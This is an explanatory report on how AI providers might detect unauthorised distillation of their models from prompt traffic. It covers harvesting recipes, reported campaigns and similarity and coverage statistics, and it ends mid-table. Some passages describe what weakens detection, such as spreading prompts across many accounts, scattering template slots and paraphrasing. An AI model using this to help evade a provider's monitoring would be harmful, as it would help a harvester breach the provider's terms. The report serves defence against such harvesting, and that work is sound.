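# Signs of capability harvesting in the prompts and tasks sent to language models

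## Why harvesting leaves marks in the prompts

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Harvesting is unauthorised distillation, in which a company (the harvester) collects the outputs of somebody else's model at scale and trains its own model on them, often in breach of the provider's terms of service.

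In the first months of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described harvesting they had found on their services. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A campaign, meaning all the exchanges collected for one harvester, usually runs through many accounts, and harvesters work to hide who owns them. But they cannot hide the prompts from whoever runs the teacher, because the teacher must receive each prompt in full to answer it.

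### Training on text alone

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces distillation to Google researchers who worked on image and speech recognition in 2015. In that original form, the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to every possible output. A company that sells access to a language model normally returns only the text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call this the black-box setting, where the usual method is to collect the teacher's responses and fine-tune the student on them.

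*SODA* (2026), a paper on a newer black-box method, describes the material for this as a set of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a prompt and $y_i$ is the teacher's response to it. Training then adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum smaller:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student writes the teacher's response given the same prompt. Lowering the sum makes the student more likely to write, word by word, what the teacher wrote. Training this way is called supervised fine-tuning.

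The harvester has to find the prompts $x_i$ that the teacher answers with $y_i$. The choice of prompts matters because the student gets practice only in what they cover. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes the same point, saying that a developer targets particular skills by choosing what to prompt and how much of it. As Toner told the senators, distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, but it can speed up or replace some phases of a longer training process. A harvester therefore usually has a particular gap to fill.

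### What a harvester wants, and how it has to ask

The simplest thing to harvest is a model's answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a test of defences against distillation, used 10,000 prompts: 3,000 competition mathematics problems from the upper difficulty levels of a public collection, 3,000 Python programming exercises, and 4,000 open-ended requests such as summaries, explanations and creative writing. The teacher model answered each prompt once, and a smaller student model trained on the answers. None of these prompts is unusual, since people regularly send mathematics problems to chatbots.

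But the answer alone is often of little use, so the harvester also wants the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Jiang measured what those steps contribute by removing them from the training data. The student's score on a mathematics test fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, lower than its score before any distillation. Its score on a programming test did not fall (91.5% with the reasoning, 93.9% without). Jiang tested one teacher and one student from the same family of models, so the exact figures may not apply to other pairs. But the contrast suggests that harvesters have a strong reason to ask for the intermediate steps in mathematics and less reason to do so in programming.

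Companies that offer reasoning models typically hide the full chain of thought from users. A harvester who wants that reasoning must therefore write prompts that get the model to include reasoning in its visible answer. The harvester may ask for every step of a hard problem, or may supply a finished answer and ask for the thinking that led to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the second technique.

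Collecting scores requires quite different prompts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A short program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable judge to tell whether somebody has moved a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking anything (an example from CNAS). A harvester without such a judge can use the teacher as its reward model, the model whose scores are used to train the student to prefer some answers over others.

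Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, published a recipe of this kind in enough detail to reconstruct the traffic. For each mathematics problem:

1. The teacher solves the problem four times, and the student makes eight attempts of its own.
2. The teacher reads all twelve solutions and writes a rubric, a list of four to twelve criteria with weights, aimed at what the student's attempts lack.
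3. The teacher checks each of the eight attempts against each criterion and returns yes or no.
4. Each attempt earns a reward equal to the weight of the criteria it passed, divided by the total weight.

In one of their examples, the problem has no solution because an expression that is always odd would have to be divisible by an even number. A reasonable but incomplete attempt met criteria worth 17 of 22 points, for a reward of 0.77. A fluent attempt with an invented derivation met only the criterion for stating a final answer, worth 5 points, for a reward of 0.23. When a judge gave each attempt a single overall score, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the method raised a small student model's score on a 2024 competition exam from about 24% to 65%.

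In this recipe, the provider receives one request that contains a problem, four good solutions and eight weaker ones, and asks for weighted criteria. It then receives requests for 32 to 96 yes-or-no verdicts per problem, all on another model's attempts. Only the recipe's first four requests, sent before these, look like they come from somebody who wants a problem solved. A cruder recipe would ask the teacher which of two answers is better, or for a mark out of ten, which also puts candidate answers into the prompt.

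Reinforcement learning does not always leave this trail. Chi and colleagues also train the student on scored attempts, but the scoring happens on their own machines. They took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and had GPT-5-Chat answer them. A second model, the discriminator $D$, then learned to give the teacher's answer $y_t$ a higher score than the student's answer $G(x)$, by reducing

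$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The student trained to raise its own score from $D$, and the two improved against each other. The largest student went from 50.0 to 52.1 on an automatic rating where the teacher itself scored 51.7. For all that machinery, the teacher did nothing except answer ordinary chat prompts.

The last kind of material is new tasks. Reinforcement learning uses up problems quickly, and good problems with checkable answers are scarce. Anthropic reports that some harvesters sought tens of thousands of unique tasks. The harvester asks the teacher to write a problem, perhaps on a given topic and at a given difficulty, and may not need the solution. CNAS also lists data cleaning, in which the harvester pastes in training material it already has and asks the model to find duplicates, errors or weak reasoning.

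### From the question back to the recipe

All this supports the inference that the questions can reveal the training recipe, because the recipe determines which questions the developer asks. Every sign in the prompts depends on this inference. For example, a developer who needs rewards from the teacher must send it something to grade, and one who needs mathematical reasoning must get the teacher to write out its reasoning steps.

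Someone who knows a harvesting recipe can predict its prompts fairly well. Inferring the recipe from the prompts is much less safe, because the recipe is only one of several explanations, and its plausibility depends on who else sends similar prompts.

The *Issue Brief* of 23 February 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists five harvesting methods. Three of them target chains of thought. The right-hand column below gives an innocent use for each of the five.

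| Method | What the harvester does | An innocent user who does much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exfiltration | Asks for written-out reasoning on hard science problems or questions about images, and stores prompt, answer and reasoning together | A student who wants to follow the solution |
| Chain-of-thought critiquing | Supplies a chain of thought and asks the model to criticise and improve it | A teacher who checks a pupil's proof |
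| Chain-of-thought autograding | Has the model grade an answer and explain its whole method of grading | A company that tests its own customer-service bot |
| Prompt generation for reinforcement learning | Sends the same prompts to teacher and student, and trains a discriminator to tell the answers apart | Anybody who asks an ordinary question |
| Synthetic data generation | Sends selected prompts and keeps the responses as a training set | A researcher who builds a data set for a study |

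According to the brief, people use every one of these methods for benign reasons, which makes detection a significant technical challenge. Toner similarly warned the senators about false positives, the innocent users whom a detector wrongly flags.

The categories are not equally useful to somebody reading prompts. The Forum's definition of autograding centers on the explanation, because the harvester wants to learn how the teacher judges. A harvester who needs a reward model may want only the number, and a prompt that asks only for a score looks rather different. The fourth method is essentially the one described by Chi and colleagues, and its name is misleading. Its distinctive step happens after the response has left the provider, so the prompt may contain nothing unusual. Synthetic data generation is so broad that it includes nearly all supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers.

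The Forum also names four capabilities that harvesters target: mathematical or scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use (writing and running code over long tasks with little supervision), multimodal processing (working with images and diagrams as well as text), and general reasoning. These are reasonable places to look first, but the list is incomplete. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek also distilled legal work and occupational writing from US models, and Alibaba distilled customer-service dialogue. Monitoring only for hard mathematics and code could miss such prompts, which are also closer to what ordinary businesses send.

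### One prompt, one account, many accounts

Some signs are visible in a single prompt. For example, a request to grade eight attempts at one problem is recognisable by its form, even to a reader who knows nothing about the sender. Other signs appear only in an account's history, such as repeated wording or prompts that cover one subject after another at increasing difficulty. Others appear only when the provider compares many accounts.

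Harvesting may be visible in one account's history or only across many accounts, depending on how the prompts are divided. If one account sent all 10,000 of Jiang's prompts, its history would contain 3,000 competition problems and 3,000 programming exercises, more than almost any individual would have a use for. If the harvester divided the same prompts evenly among 1,000 accounts, each would send about three mathematics problems, three Python exercises and four requests for a summary or a story, which an undergraduate might send in a week. The student model would learn exactly as much, but nobody could detect the harvesting from a single account's history. Anthropic likewise describes prompts that seem benign individually but form a pattern across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

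Detection research has moved towards the higher levels for this reason. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares whole windows of queries, rather than single queries, with past queries from innocent users. A window may cover one account, a group of accounts, or everything that arrives in a short period. An alarm means that the window differs from normal traffic, but does not identify which prompts in it came from a harvester.

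Comparing accounts is easiest when the provider knows which ones belong together, and harvesters try to hide this. The resellers they use can replace a customer's identity and network address but, according to CNAS, cannot disguise the prompts themselves. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers the case where all attempts to link accounts have failed and only the queries remain. It concludes that monitoring the queries is still worthwhile as "a filter, not a wall".

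Jiang is more pessimistic. *DistillGuard* states that, from the provider's side, "a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one". This claim is about a single query, and it leaves open whether many queries taken together can be distinguished. The paper leaves detection by query patterns or rate limits out of its experiments, but later names query detection among the few defences that might protect a provider without making the service worse for legitimate users. The claim is also a premise of the paper rather than a result, since Jiang tested what happens when a provider alters its responses and never tried to tell two sets of prompts apart.

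Applied to single prompts, Jiang's statement is right for some harvesting recipes and too strong for others. It is too strong for prompts like those of Hong and colleagues, which include a rubric and several attempts by a weaker model. Such a prompt is easy to tell from a homework question but hard to tell from one that a company sends to evaluate its own product, so it rules out some explanations without establishing that harvesting is the right one. When the harvester collects plain answers, Jiang's statement holds almost by definition. Chi and colleagues, for example, trained a student model by sending GPT-5-Chat 200,000 prompts from a record of real people's conversations, and each prompt had the same wording as the original question.

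## Prompts built from templates

Chi and colleagues could use real people's questions because they wanted a student model that was better at conversation in general. Such questions help less when a developer wants one particular skill, since few people may have asked about it. A common alternative is to write a single prompt with gaps and have a program fill them thousands of times.

The introductory example in NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer*, the documentation for a tool that generates training data, is the prompt "Write a casual and formal greeting in" followed by a gap, which the program fills with a language from a list of five. The sentence is a template and the gap is a slot. The five possible prompts form a prompt family, a set of prompts that share the same fixed wording and differ only in what fills the slots. Real pipelines work the same way, with longer templates and more slots.

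### From 175 tasks to 52,000

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wanted to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions without paying people to write tens of thousands of examples. They wrote 175 "seed" tasks by hand. Each request to the model listed eight tasks, six handwritten and two that the model had invented earlier, under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:". The list ended with an empty "Task 9:", so the model continued it with new tasks.

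Three more templates processed the results. One of them, used to check whether a new task was a classification task, contained 31 worked examples, and only its last line changed from one task to the next. Wang and colleagues ended up with 52,445 instructions, so their pipeline must have sent nearly the same prompt more than 52,000 times.

Self-Instruct limited repetition in the tasks it collected, but not in the prompts that requested them. It kept a new task only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing task was below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares it with the length of the texts. A harvester that has the teacher model invent tasks therefore sends repetitive prompts. If it instead invents and filters tasks on its own machines and sends the teacher only those that pass, its prompts may be very varied.

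Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on its own output. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to distill a stronger model. The Stanford team spent less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 instructions with answers, and less than $100 to fine-tune a small Meta model on them. When five team members compared the two models' answers blind, the fine-tuned model won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team published its method and data but restricted the model to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

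The Alpaca template asked for 20 diverse tasks, listed numbered requirements (such as not repeating verbs), gave three examples and ended at number 4, where the model continued the list. Each response could therefore contain at most 17 new tasks. Collecting 52,000 tasks took at least 3,000 requests, each with the same opening of more than 200 words.

### A present-day pipeline

Newer templates also specify the format of the response. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) put two seed questions into each prompt and asked for a new question of similar difficulty, with a worked solution. The model had to put the question and the final answer between fixed markers so that a program could extract them. With 893 seed questions, this one template could produce nearly 400,000 different prompts, one for each possible pair.

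Nathawani, in *Structured Outputs for Nemotron*, published a complete pipeline with its source code. The aim was to train NVIDIA's Nemotron models to write valid JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The demonstration version works as follows:

1. The program picks a topic from a list of 20, such as study techniques or sleep habits, and draws values for other slots.
2. It asks the model to design a schema, a description of the fields that a JSON object must have. The prompt ends with an order to return only the JSON object.
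3. It asks for a conversation about the topic, with the schema pasted into the prompt.
4. It asks for a JSON object based on the conversation and the schema.
5. Two further prompts ask the model to judge the schema and the object.

The schema template has slots for the topic, the strictness of the schema (two values) and the number of fields (three values), which makes 120 possible prompts. Each record takes five requests, one from each of five families, and most of these requests include text the model has just written. The full version produced 9,949 records. In April 2026, Nathawani, Meyer and Van Segbroeck described a larger pipeline for database queries, which kept 96,500 records.

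None of this was harvesting, because Nathawani used Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, and Yu and colleagues also used open models. But the same code would run against a closed model if someone changed the model's name and supplied an API key.

The full version of Nathawani's pipeline also varies the instructions, which can be short or long, formal or neutral, and it puts the instruction, schema and document in six different orders. This is meant to improve training, since a student model that has seen only one layout may come to depend on it. NVIDIA lists another pipeline that generates thousands of alternative prompt openings for a similar reason. So a harvester who follows good engineering practice may vary its templates without trying to hide them.

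### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese AI companies. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, or about seven a day if spread over three months, which is well within what one busy person might send.

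Anthropic printed a 35-word approximation of one of the prompts. The instructions are to act as an "expert data analyst" with statistical rigour and domain knowledge, and to provide insights rather than "summaries or visualizations", with the insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". A consultancy might use the same words in its own research tool, and Anthropic accepts that the prompt may seem benign on its own. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow capability. To see such a pattern, a provider has to count similar prompts across accounts instead of counting each account's prompts separately.

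Anthropic names highly repetitive structure as a hallmark of harvesting, along with massive volume in a few areas and content that matches what is most valuable for training. It identified the three companies through network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies, not through the wording of their prompts. It gave no figure for how many legitimate customers send equally repetitive prompts, so the disclosure shows that these campaigns used templates but not how well templates distinguish harvesters from other users.

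Harvesting continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including one in which Alibaba's pipeline added a fixed prompt to every request. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had reduced harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent.

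### How to find a prompt family

Khilar (2026) points out in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* that providers do not publish their detection methods. The techniques below are standard ways to find near-duplicate text. A provider could apply them to its logs, but none has confirmed using them in this form.

**Shingles and Jaccard similarity.** A search for identical prompts fails as soon as one slot changes. The usual remedy is to cut each prompt into overlapping runs of words, known as shingles. With three words to a shingle, Anthropic's sample begins "you are an", "are an expert", "an expert data". The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of different shingles that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains:

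$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose two 50-word prompts share their first 40 words and then differ completely. Each has 48 three-word shingles, of which 38 lie wholly inside the shared opening and 10 are unique to that prompt. Together they have 38 + 10 + 10 = 58 different shingles, so their similarity is 38/58, or about 0.66.

Comparing two prompts is easy, but 16 million prompts make about 128 trillion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, comparing every pair would take about four years.

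**MinHash** replaces each prompt with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random but never changes for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each prompt. In the example, each of the 58 shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number. The program keeps the same number for both prompts if that shingle is one of the 38 they share, and different numbers otherwise, so the chance of a match is 38/58, which is exactly the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the prompts.

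**Locality-sensitive hashing.** Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still 128 trillion pairs of them. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of the comparisons by sorting. The program cuts each signature into 20 bands of 5 rows (a row is one number). For each band, it puts prompts with the same five numbers into the same bucket, and it then compares only prompts that have shared a bucket at least once. If two prompts have similarity $s$, one band matches with probability $s^5$, so the chance that at least one of the 20 matches is

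$$1 - (1 - s^5)^{20}$$

For the two example prompts this is about 92%. At similarity 0.1 it is about 0.02%, so the program skips nearly all unrelated pairs. The result depends heavily on where the slots are:

| Two 50-word prompts that... | Shared shingles | Similarity | Chance of pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| differ in one word near the middle | 45 of 51 | 0.88 | over 99.9% |
| differ in the last ten words | 38 of 58 | 0.66 | 92% |
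| differ in five words, spread out | 33 of 63 | 0.52 | 55% |
| differ in ten words, spread out | 18 of 78 | 0.23 | 1.3% |
| have only some stock phrases in common | about 9 of 87 | 0.10 | 0.02% |

Missing 8% of pairs does little harm, because a prompt in a large family has to match only a few of its thousands of other members. Scattered slots are a much bigger problem. Ten new words at the end of a prompt change 10 shingles, but ten spread through it change 30, because each one falls in three separate shingles. The provider could loosen the settings to 50 bands of 2 rows, which would pair the scattered prompts about 94% of the time but also match about 40% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.1. ROUGE-L gives 0.8 for both kinds of change, since it allows gaps. However, it requires comparing prompts two at a time, so it works better as a second check on a smaller set.

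Long slots also lower the similarity between prompts built from the same template. If the same 40 words introduce two different 1,000-word documents, the similarity of the two prompts is only about 0.02. Comparing just the first 50 words solves this when the instruction comes first, but in Nathawani's pipeline it comes first in only two of the six orderings.

**Template extraction.** A provider can recover the template behind a group of similar prompts by lining them up. The words that stay the same are the fixed wording, and the places where the prompts differ are the slots. *APISENSOR* (2026) presents a method of this kind for web addresses, which turns two paths ending in items/123 and items/456 into one template with a wildcard in place of the number. Prompts are harder to align because their slots can hold anything from one word to a whole document. But the result is equally useful,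 because the provider gets both the template and a list of everything that went into its slots.

**Embeddings.** A harvester can also have a model paraphrase the whole template, which leaves few shingles in common. To catch this, the provider can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

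$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A clustering program then groups prompts whose embeddings are close. "Act as a senior statistician and explain every step behind your findings" shares no three-word sequence with Anthropic's sample, but their embeddings would probably be fairly close.

Embeddings mix the subject of a prompt with its form, so two students' questions about the same integral will have similar embeddings, while prompts from one template applied to tax law and to beekeeping may have very different ones. It helps to extract templates first and embed only their fixed wording. *APISENSOR* also groups traffic by structure before meaning, because clustering raw traffic by meaning is often unstable and compute-intensive.

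In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a content test caught simulated campaigns 79% of the time when they sent generated mathematics problems, and 94% of the time when a fixed template preceded each problem. It also caught campaigns of human-written problems with no added template 94% of the time. The test responded mainly to subject matter, finding coordinated groups that concentrated on topics rare in ordinary traffic. Sending four rephrasings of every problem lowered detection only from 88% to 80%.

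A simpler approach is to measure how much the wording varies within each account. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) does this in a simulation with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The average perplexity of a harvesting account's prompts overlaps with that of a heavy legitimate user's, but the harvesting account's spread is much smaller, at about 0.15 against 0.8. These numbers are settings of the simulation, not measurements of real traffic. The comparison is also easy, because the simulated legitimate user makes only a quarter of their requests through the programming interface, and a company's automated job would have a narrow spread too.

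### Innocent templates

Nearly every application built on a language model sends a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before each user's message. A service that helps tenants write to their landlords might send the same 500 words a million times, each time followed by whatever the tenant typed. A retailer that sorts 50,000 product reviews overnight sends the same instruction 50,000 times, each time with a different review. Both sets of prompts are prompt families by any of the measures above. A provider that treated repetition as proof of harvesting would have to suspect a large share of its business customers.

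Evaluations are harder to tell apart from harvesting, because their slots contain test questions on the skills that harvesters want. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, innocent groups that ran GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, from 3 or 10 accounts set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, as often as the simulated harvesters did. Groups that ran MMLU, a much broader test, set it off in 2–7% of weeks. The paper therefore advises providers to treat an alarm as "a pointer for review, not a verdict".

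Some innocent users even follow the Alpaca recipe. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) describes training a model to find mentions of datasets in research papers. The researchers had too few labelled examples, so they generated more through OpenAI's API. Their templates combined seed examples with slots for the kind of mention, the subject (health, education, agriculture) and details such as the year.

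*STILTS-NLI* (2026) reports a similar effort to train a small model that turns plain-language requests into commands for STILTS, software for processing astronomical tables. The researchers had closed models write a few thousand prompt-response pairs in JSON, and told the models that the examples were for fine-tuning a language model. A filter for requests that mention training would flag these prompts but miss those from harvesters who don't state their purpose.

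People also reuse published prompt wording. The Stanford Alpaca code repository contains the fixed template that the team used for fine-tuning, which begins by introducing an instruction that describes a task. The Alan Turing Institute's *Generating the prompts for experiments* shows researchers using the same template to build prompts for their own experiments. Well-known wording like this in the logs shows little more than where the sender copied it from.

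### What narrows the field

The most useful check is whether the same family of prompts appears in supposedly unrelated accounts. The tenants' letter service has its own system prompt, which normally comes only from that company's accounts. But if 300 customers with different names and addresses all send variants of one unpublished 35-word instruction, their prompts probably come from the same source.

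That source may still be innocent. Users of the same coding tool may all send the same system prompt, and everyone who tries NVIDIA's introductory example sends the same request for a greeting. The provider therefore needs a list of templates that are public or belong to popular software, to set them aside first. A company may also spread one queue of work over several of its own keys. Khilar, who studies the timing of requests, included such a company in the experiments because it looks exactly like a campaign. The provider then has to find out whether the accounts openly belong to one customer.

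The contents of the slots help to separate these cases. People who type into an application make spelling mistakes, ask follow-up questions and change the subject, while a program that fills slots from a task list produces clean labels, such as "Study techniques", in the same form every time. The way the list is spread across accounts can be even more revealing. If many accounts together work through a list and rarely repeat each other's items, somebody has probably divided up the work. Two companies that independently run a 1,000-question test will each send all 1,000 questions, but two accounts that draw on one shared queue may send 500 each, with no question in common.

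Output formats are weaker evidence, because ordinary software also needs responses that a program can read. Field names are more informative than the use of JSON. A shop that extracts details from product descriptions asks for a price and a size, whereas each record in the Alpaca data has an instruction, an optional input and an output. Yu and colleagues' template marks off a question and its final answer. Fields like these suggest that somebody is making training data, but not necessarily harvesting capabilities, as the astronomy example shows.

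A large volume of similar prompts is not proof of harvesting either. NVIDIA describes a workflow that produces 500,000 unique financial headlines for training specialised models. It alternates between generating headlines and removing those with similar meanings, using the same kind of comparison that a provider might use to find families of similar prompts. NVIDIA's *How to Build License-Compliant Synthetic Data Pipelines for AI Model Distillation* uses the same tool to fill templates with sampled values, collect a model's answers and have a model score them for distillation. Unlike harvesting, this workflow uses models whose licences permit distillation, but the prompts would not show that.

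## Which tasks are asked, and how evenly

The lists that fill a template's slots also determine which tasks the student model is trained on. Nathawani's demonstration used 20 everyday topics, but a developer could as easily supply every subject in a university prospectus, or a single programming language. Task coverage is how an account's or a campaign's prompts are spread across subjects, skills and levels of difficulty.

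A harvesting campaign may work systematically through subjects or difficulty levels, asking as many questions about forestry as about software, or it may devote nearly all its prompts to one valuable skill. To recognise either pattern, a provider has to know the mix of tasks and wording in its ordinary traffic.

### Recipes that lead to a sweep

Self-Instruct and Alpaca had a model invent tasks from a few examples, which left the choice of subjects largely to chance. GLAN, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, used a curriculum instead:

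1. GPT-4 drafted a tree of human knowledge, which people then checked. It ended in 126 disciplines.
2. For each discipline, the model listed subjects, and for each subject it wrote a syllabus with class sessions and key concepts.
3. A program picked sessions and concepts from a syllabus and asked for homework questions about them.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, answered the questions.

One pipeline produced 10 million questions with answers. The provider of a model used this way would first see requests for subject lists and syllabuses, then homework for courses that no student is taking. Small disciplines get full syllabuses just as popular ones do.

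Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023 with their WizardLM model, makes tasks harder in steps. They started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them in four rounds, producing about 250,000 instructions. Some rewrites added a constraint or more steps of reasoning, and others created a new task in the same area. For example, a request to sort a list of names might become a request to sort it by surname, and then to do so for a file too large for the computer's memory. The provider receives increasingly hard versions of the same task, and from the second round onwards each prompt contains text that its model wrote earlier.

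In s1 (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues selected questions by both subject and difficulty. They gathered about 59,000 questions from 16 sources and collected a Gemini model's reasoning and answer for each. They then discarded badly formatted items and every question that either of two smaller models could solve. From the rest, they drew from 50 subject areas with equal probability until they had 1,000 questions, which were enough to train a strong student model.

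The final 1,000 questions are hard and balanced across subjects, but Google's servers received all 59,000 because the selection came after the answers. A balanced training set therefore does not have to come from balanced prompts. A developer who wanted to save money would filter first and send only the hard questions. The provider would then see many subjects but almost no easy questions, which is unusual in itself because people often ask chatbots easy questions.

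### Recipes that lead to concentration

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) distinguish two aims of distillation. Task-agnostic distillation tries to reproduce the teacher's general ability to follow instructions, so its prompts have to span many domains and it usually needs a much larger budget. Task-specific distillation transfers one capability, such as mathematical reasoning or code generation. They consider task-specific distillation the more relevant threat to companies that sell access to a model, because a harvester can spend its whole budget on the skill it values most.

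Their proposed defence depends on this concentration. The provider chooses the random seed for each response from the meaning of the query and the number of times that account has already asked something similar. A single customer notices nothing, but if 50 accounts ask similar questions, their responses share the same seeds, so the harvester gets less variety than it paid for. A broad campaign would presumably lose less variety, because fewer of its queries are similar.

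OpenThoughts, a 2025 project that compared recipes for reasoning data, got better results from one or two good sources of questions than from a wider mix, which gives harvesters another reason to concentrate their prompts. Its final data set had 850,000 mathematics examples (71% of the total), 250,000 programming examples and 100,000 science examples. The teacher was an open model, so this was not harvesting, but anybody who followed the same recipe with a closed model would send it mostly mathematics.

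Some newer campaigns reuse customers' requests instead of choosing tasks themselves. According to Anthropic's September report, Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations and coding sessions to Claude, in more than 400,000 requests over 20 days. DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded selected requests. The tasks in such campaigns reflect what customers want. DeepSeek's selection would skew its tasks toward programming, but the mix of languages, problems and difficulty within programming would be that of real developers.

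### What people ordinarily ask

Several studies have sorted large numbers of real conversations by topic. *ShareChat* (2025) classified messages from five chatbot platforms. On average, 39.6% were requests for information, 12.4% were requests for technical help, and 19.0% fitted no clear category. The platforms differed widely. On Perplexity, which works like a search engine, 63.3% of messages were requests for information.

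*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, separates work, coursework and personal conversations, and finds that much of the work use is writing. *compar:IA* (2026) describes more than 175,000 conversations from a French government site where people compare chatbots. Most were about learning, advice, creating content or finding information. Requests varied by subject, with people mainly wanting advice about health, explanations of science, and finished text in creative fields.

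That last finding suggests that a provider could also recognise a sweep by counting how often each subject is paired with each kind of request. A program that crosses every subject with every kind of request produces pairs that people rarely use, such as short stories about kidney function. Separate counts of subjects and kinds of request could miss these pairs, because each part might be common on its own.

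Hard mathematics, which harvesters often want, is rare in ordinary chat. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* uses ChatGPT conversations as its baseline, and only 1.48% of those queries fell in the region useful to a mathematics campaign. Programming is much more common. In Anthropic's 2025 usage studies, computer and mathematical work made up more than a third of conversations with Claude, so the queries of a campaign for coding skills would fall in the largest category of that company's traffic.

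A provider cannot simply use another company's baseline. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how three companies classified their conversations. Anthropic matched about a million to specific tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Microsoft (about 200,000 conversations) and OpenAI (about a million) used broader "work activities" from the same database, so the resulting shares are not directly comparable. Chatbot conversations are also a poor guide to traffic through a programming interface, where harvesters' requests are mixed with those from companies' automated jobs.

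Sorting prompts into categories introduces errors. *ShareChat*'s classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of a sample of 100 messages. Suppose a classifier with that accuracy sorts prompts into 50 categories and its mistakes are spread evenly. In a category that really holds 1% of traffic, about 30% of the prompts assigned to it would belong elsewhere. A provider therefore measures rare categories least accurately, even though a harvester stands out most in them.

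Baselines also change over time. When *The Limits of Query Monitoring* set its alarm thresholds once, using data from early weeks, the alarms went off in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, instead of the intended 1%. Recalculating the thresholds from recent weeks kept the false alarm rate of its main test close to 1%.

### Measuring evenness and distance

Suppose a provider sorts prompts into ten subjects and five levels of difficulty, which makes a grid of 50 cells. It could judge difficulty as s1 did, by checking whether smaller models solve the problem. For each account, it then works out $p_i$, the share of prompts in cell $i$. Entropy measures how evenly the prompts fill the grid:

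$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The result is in bits. If all the prompts are in one cell, the entropy is 0. An even sweep, with 2% in every cell, has the maximum of $\log_2 50$, or 5.64 bits. An account with 40% of its prompts in each of two cells and 2.5% in each of eight others has

$$2 \times 0.4 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.4} + 8 \times 0.025 \times \log_2 \frac{1}{0.025} = 2.12 \text{ bits}$$

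Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of cells, which is 50 for the sweep and about 4.4 for the concentrated account, even though that account covers ten cells.

Entropy ignores which cells the prompts are in. An account that asks only for recipes and one that asks only for olympiad geometry both score 0. Kullback–Leibler divergence adds the comparison with ordinary use. If $b_i$ is the baseline share of cell $i$, then

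$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{50} p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{b_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the account has exactly the baseline mix, and it grows when the account has a large share of its prompts in cells that others seldom use. If an account has 95% of its prompts in a cell that holds 1% of the baseline, that cell adds $0.95 \times \log_2 95$, or 6.24 bits. The other 5% of prompts can reduce the total by at most 0.22 bits, when they follow the baseline proportions, so the account diverges by at least 6.0 bits. An honest firm that specialised in the same subject would get the same score.

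For a fuller comparison, let the baseline have ten popular cells with 6% of traffic each and forty rare cells with 1% each:

| Account | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
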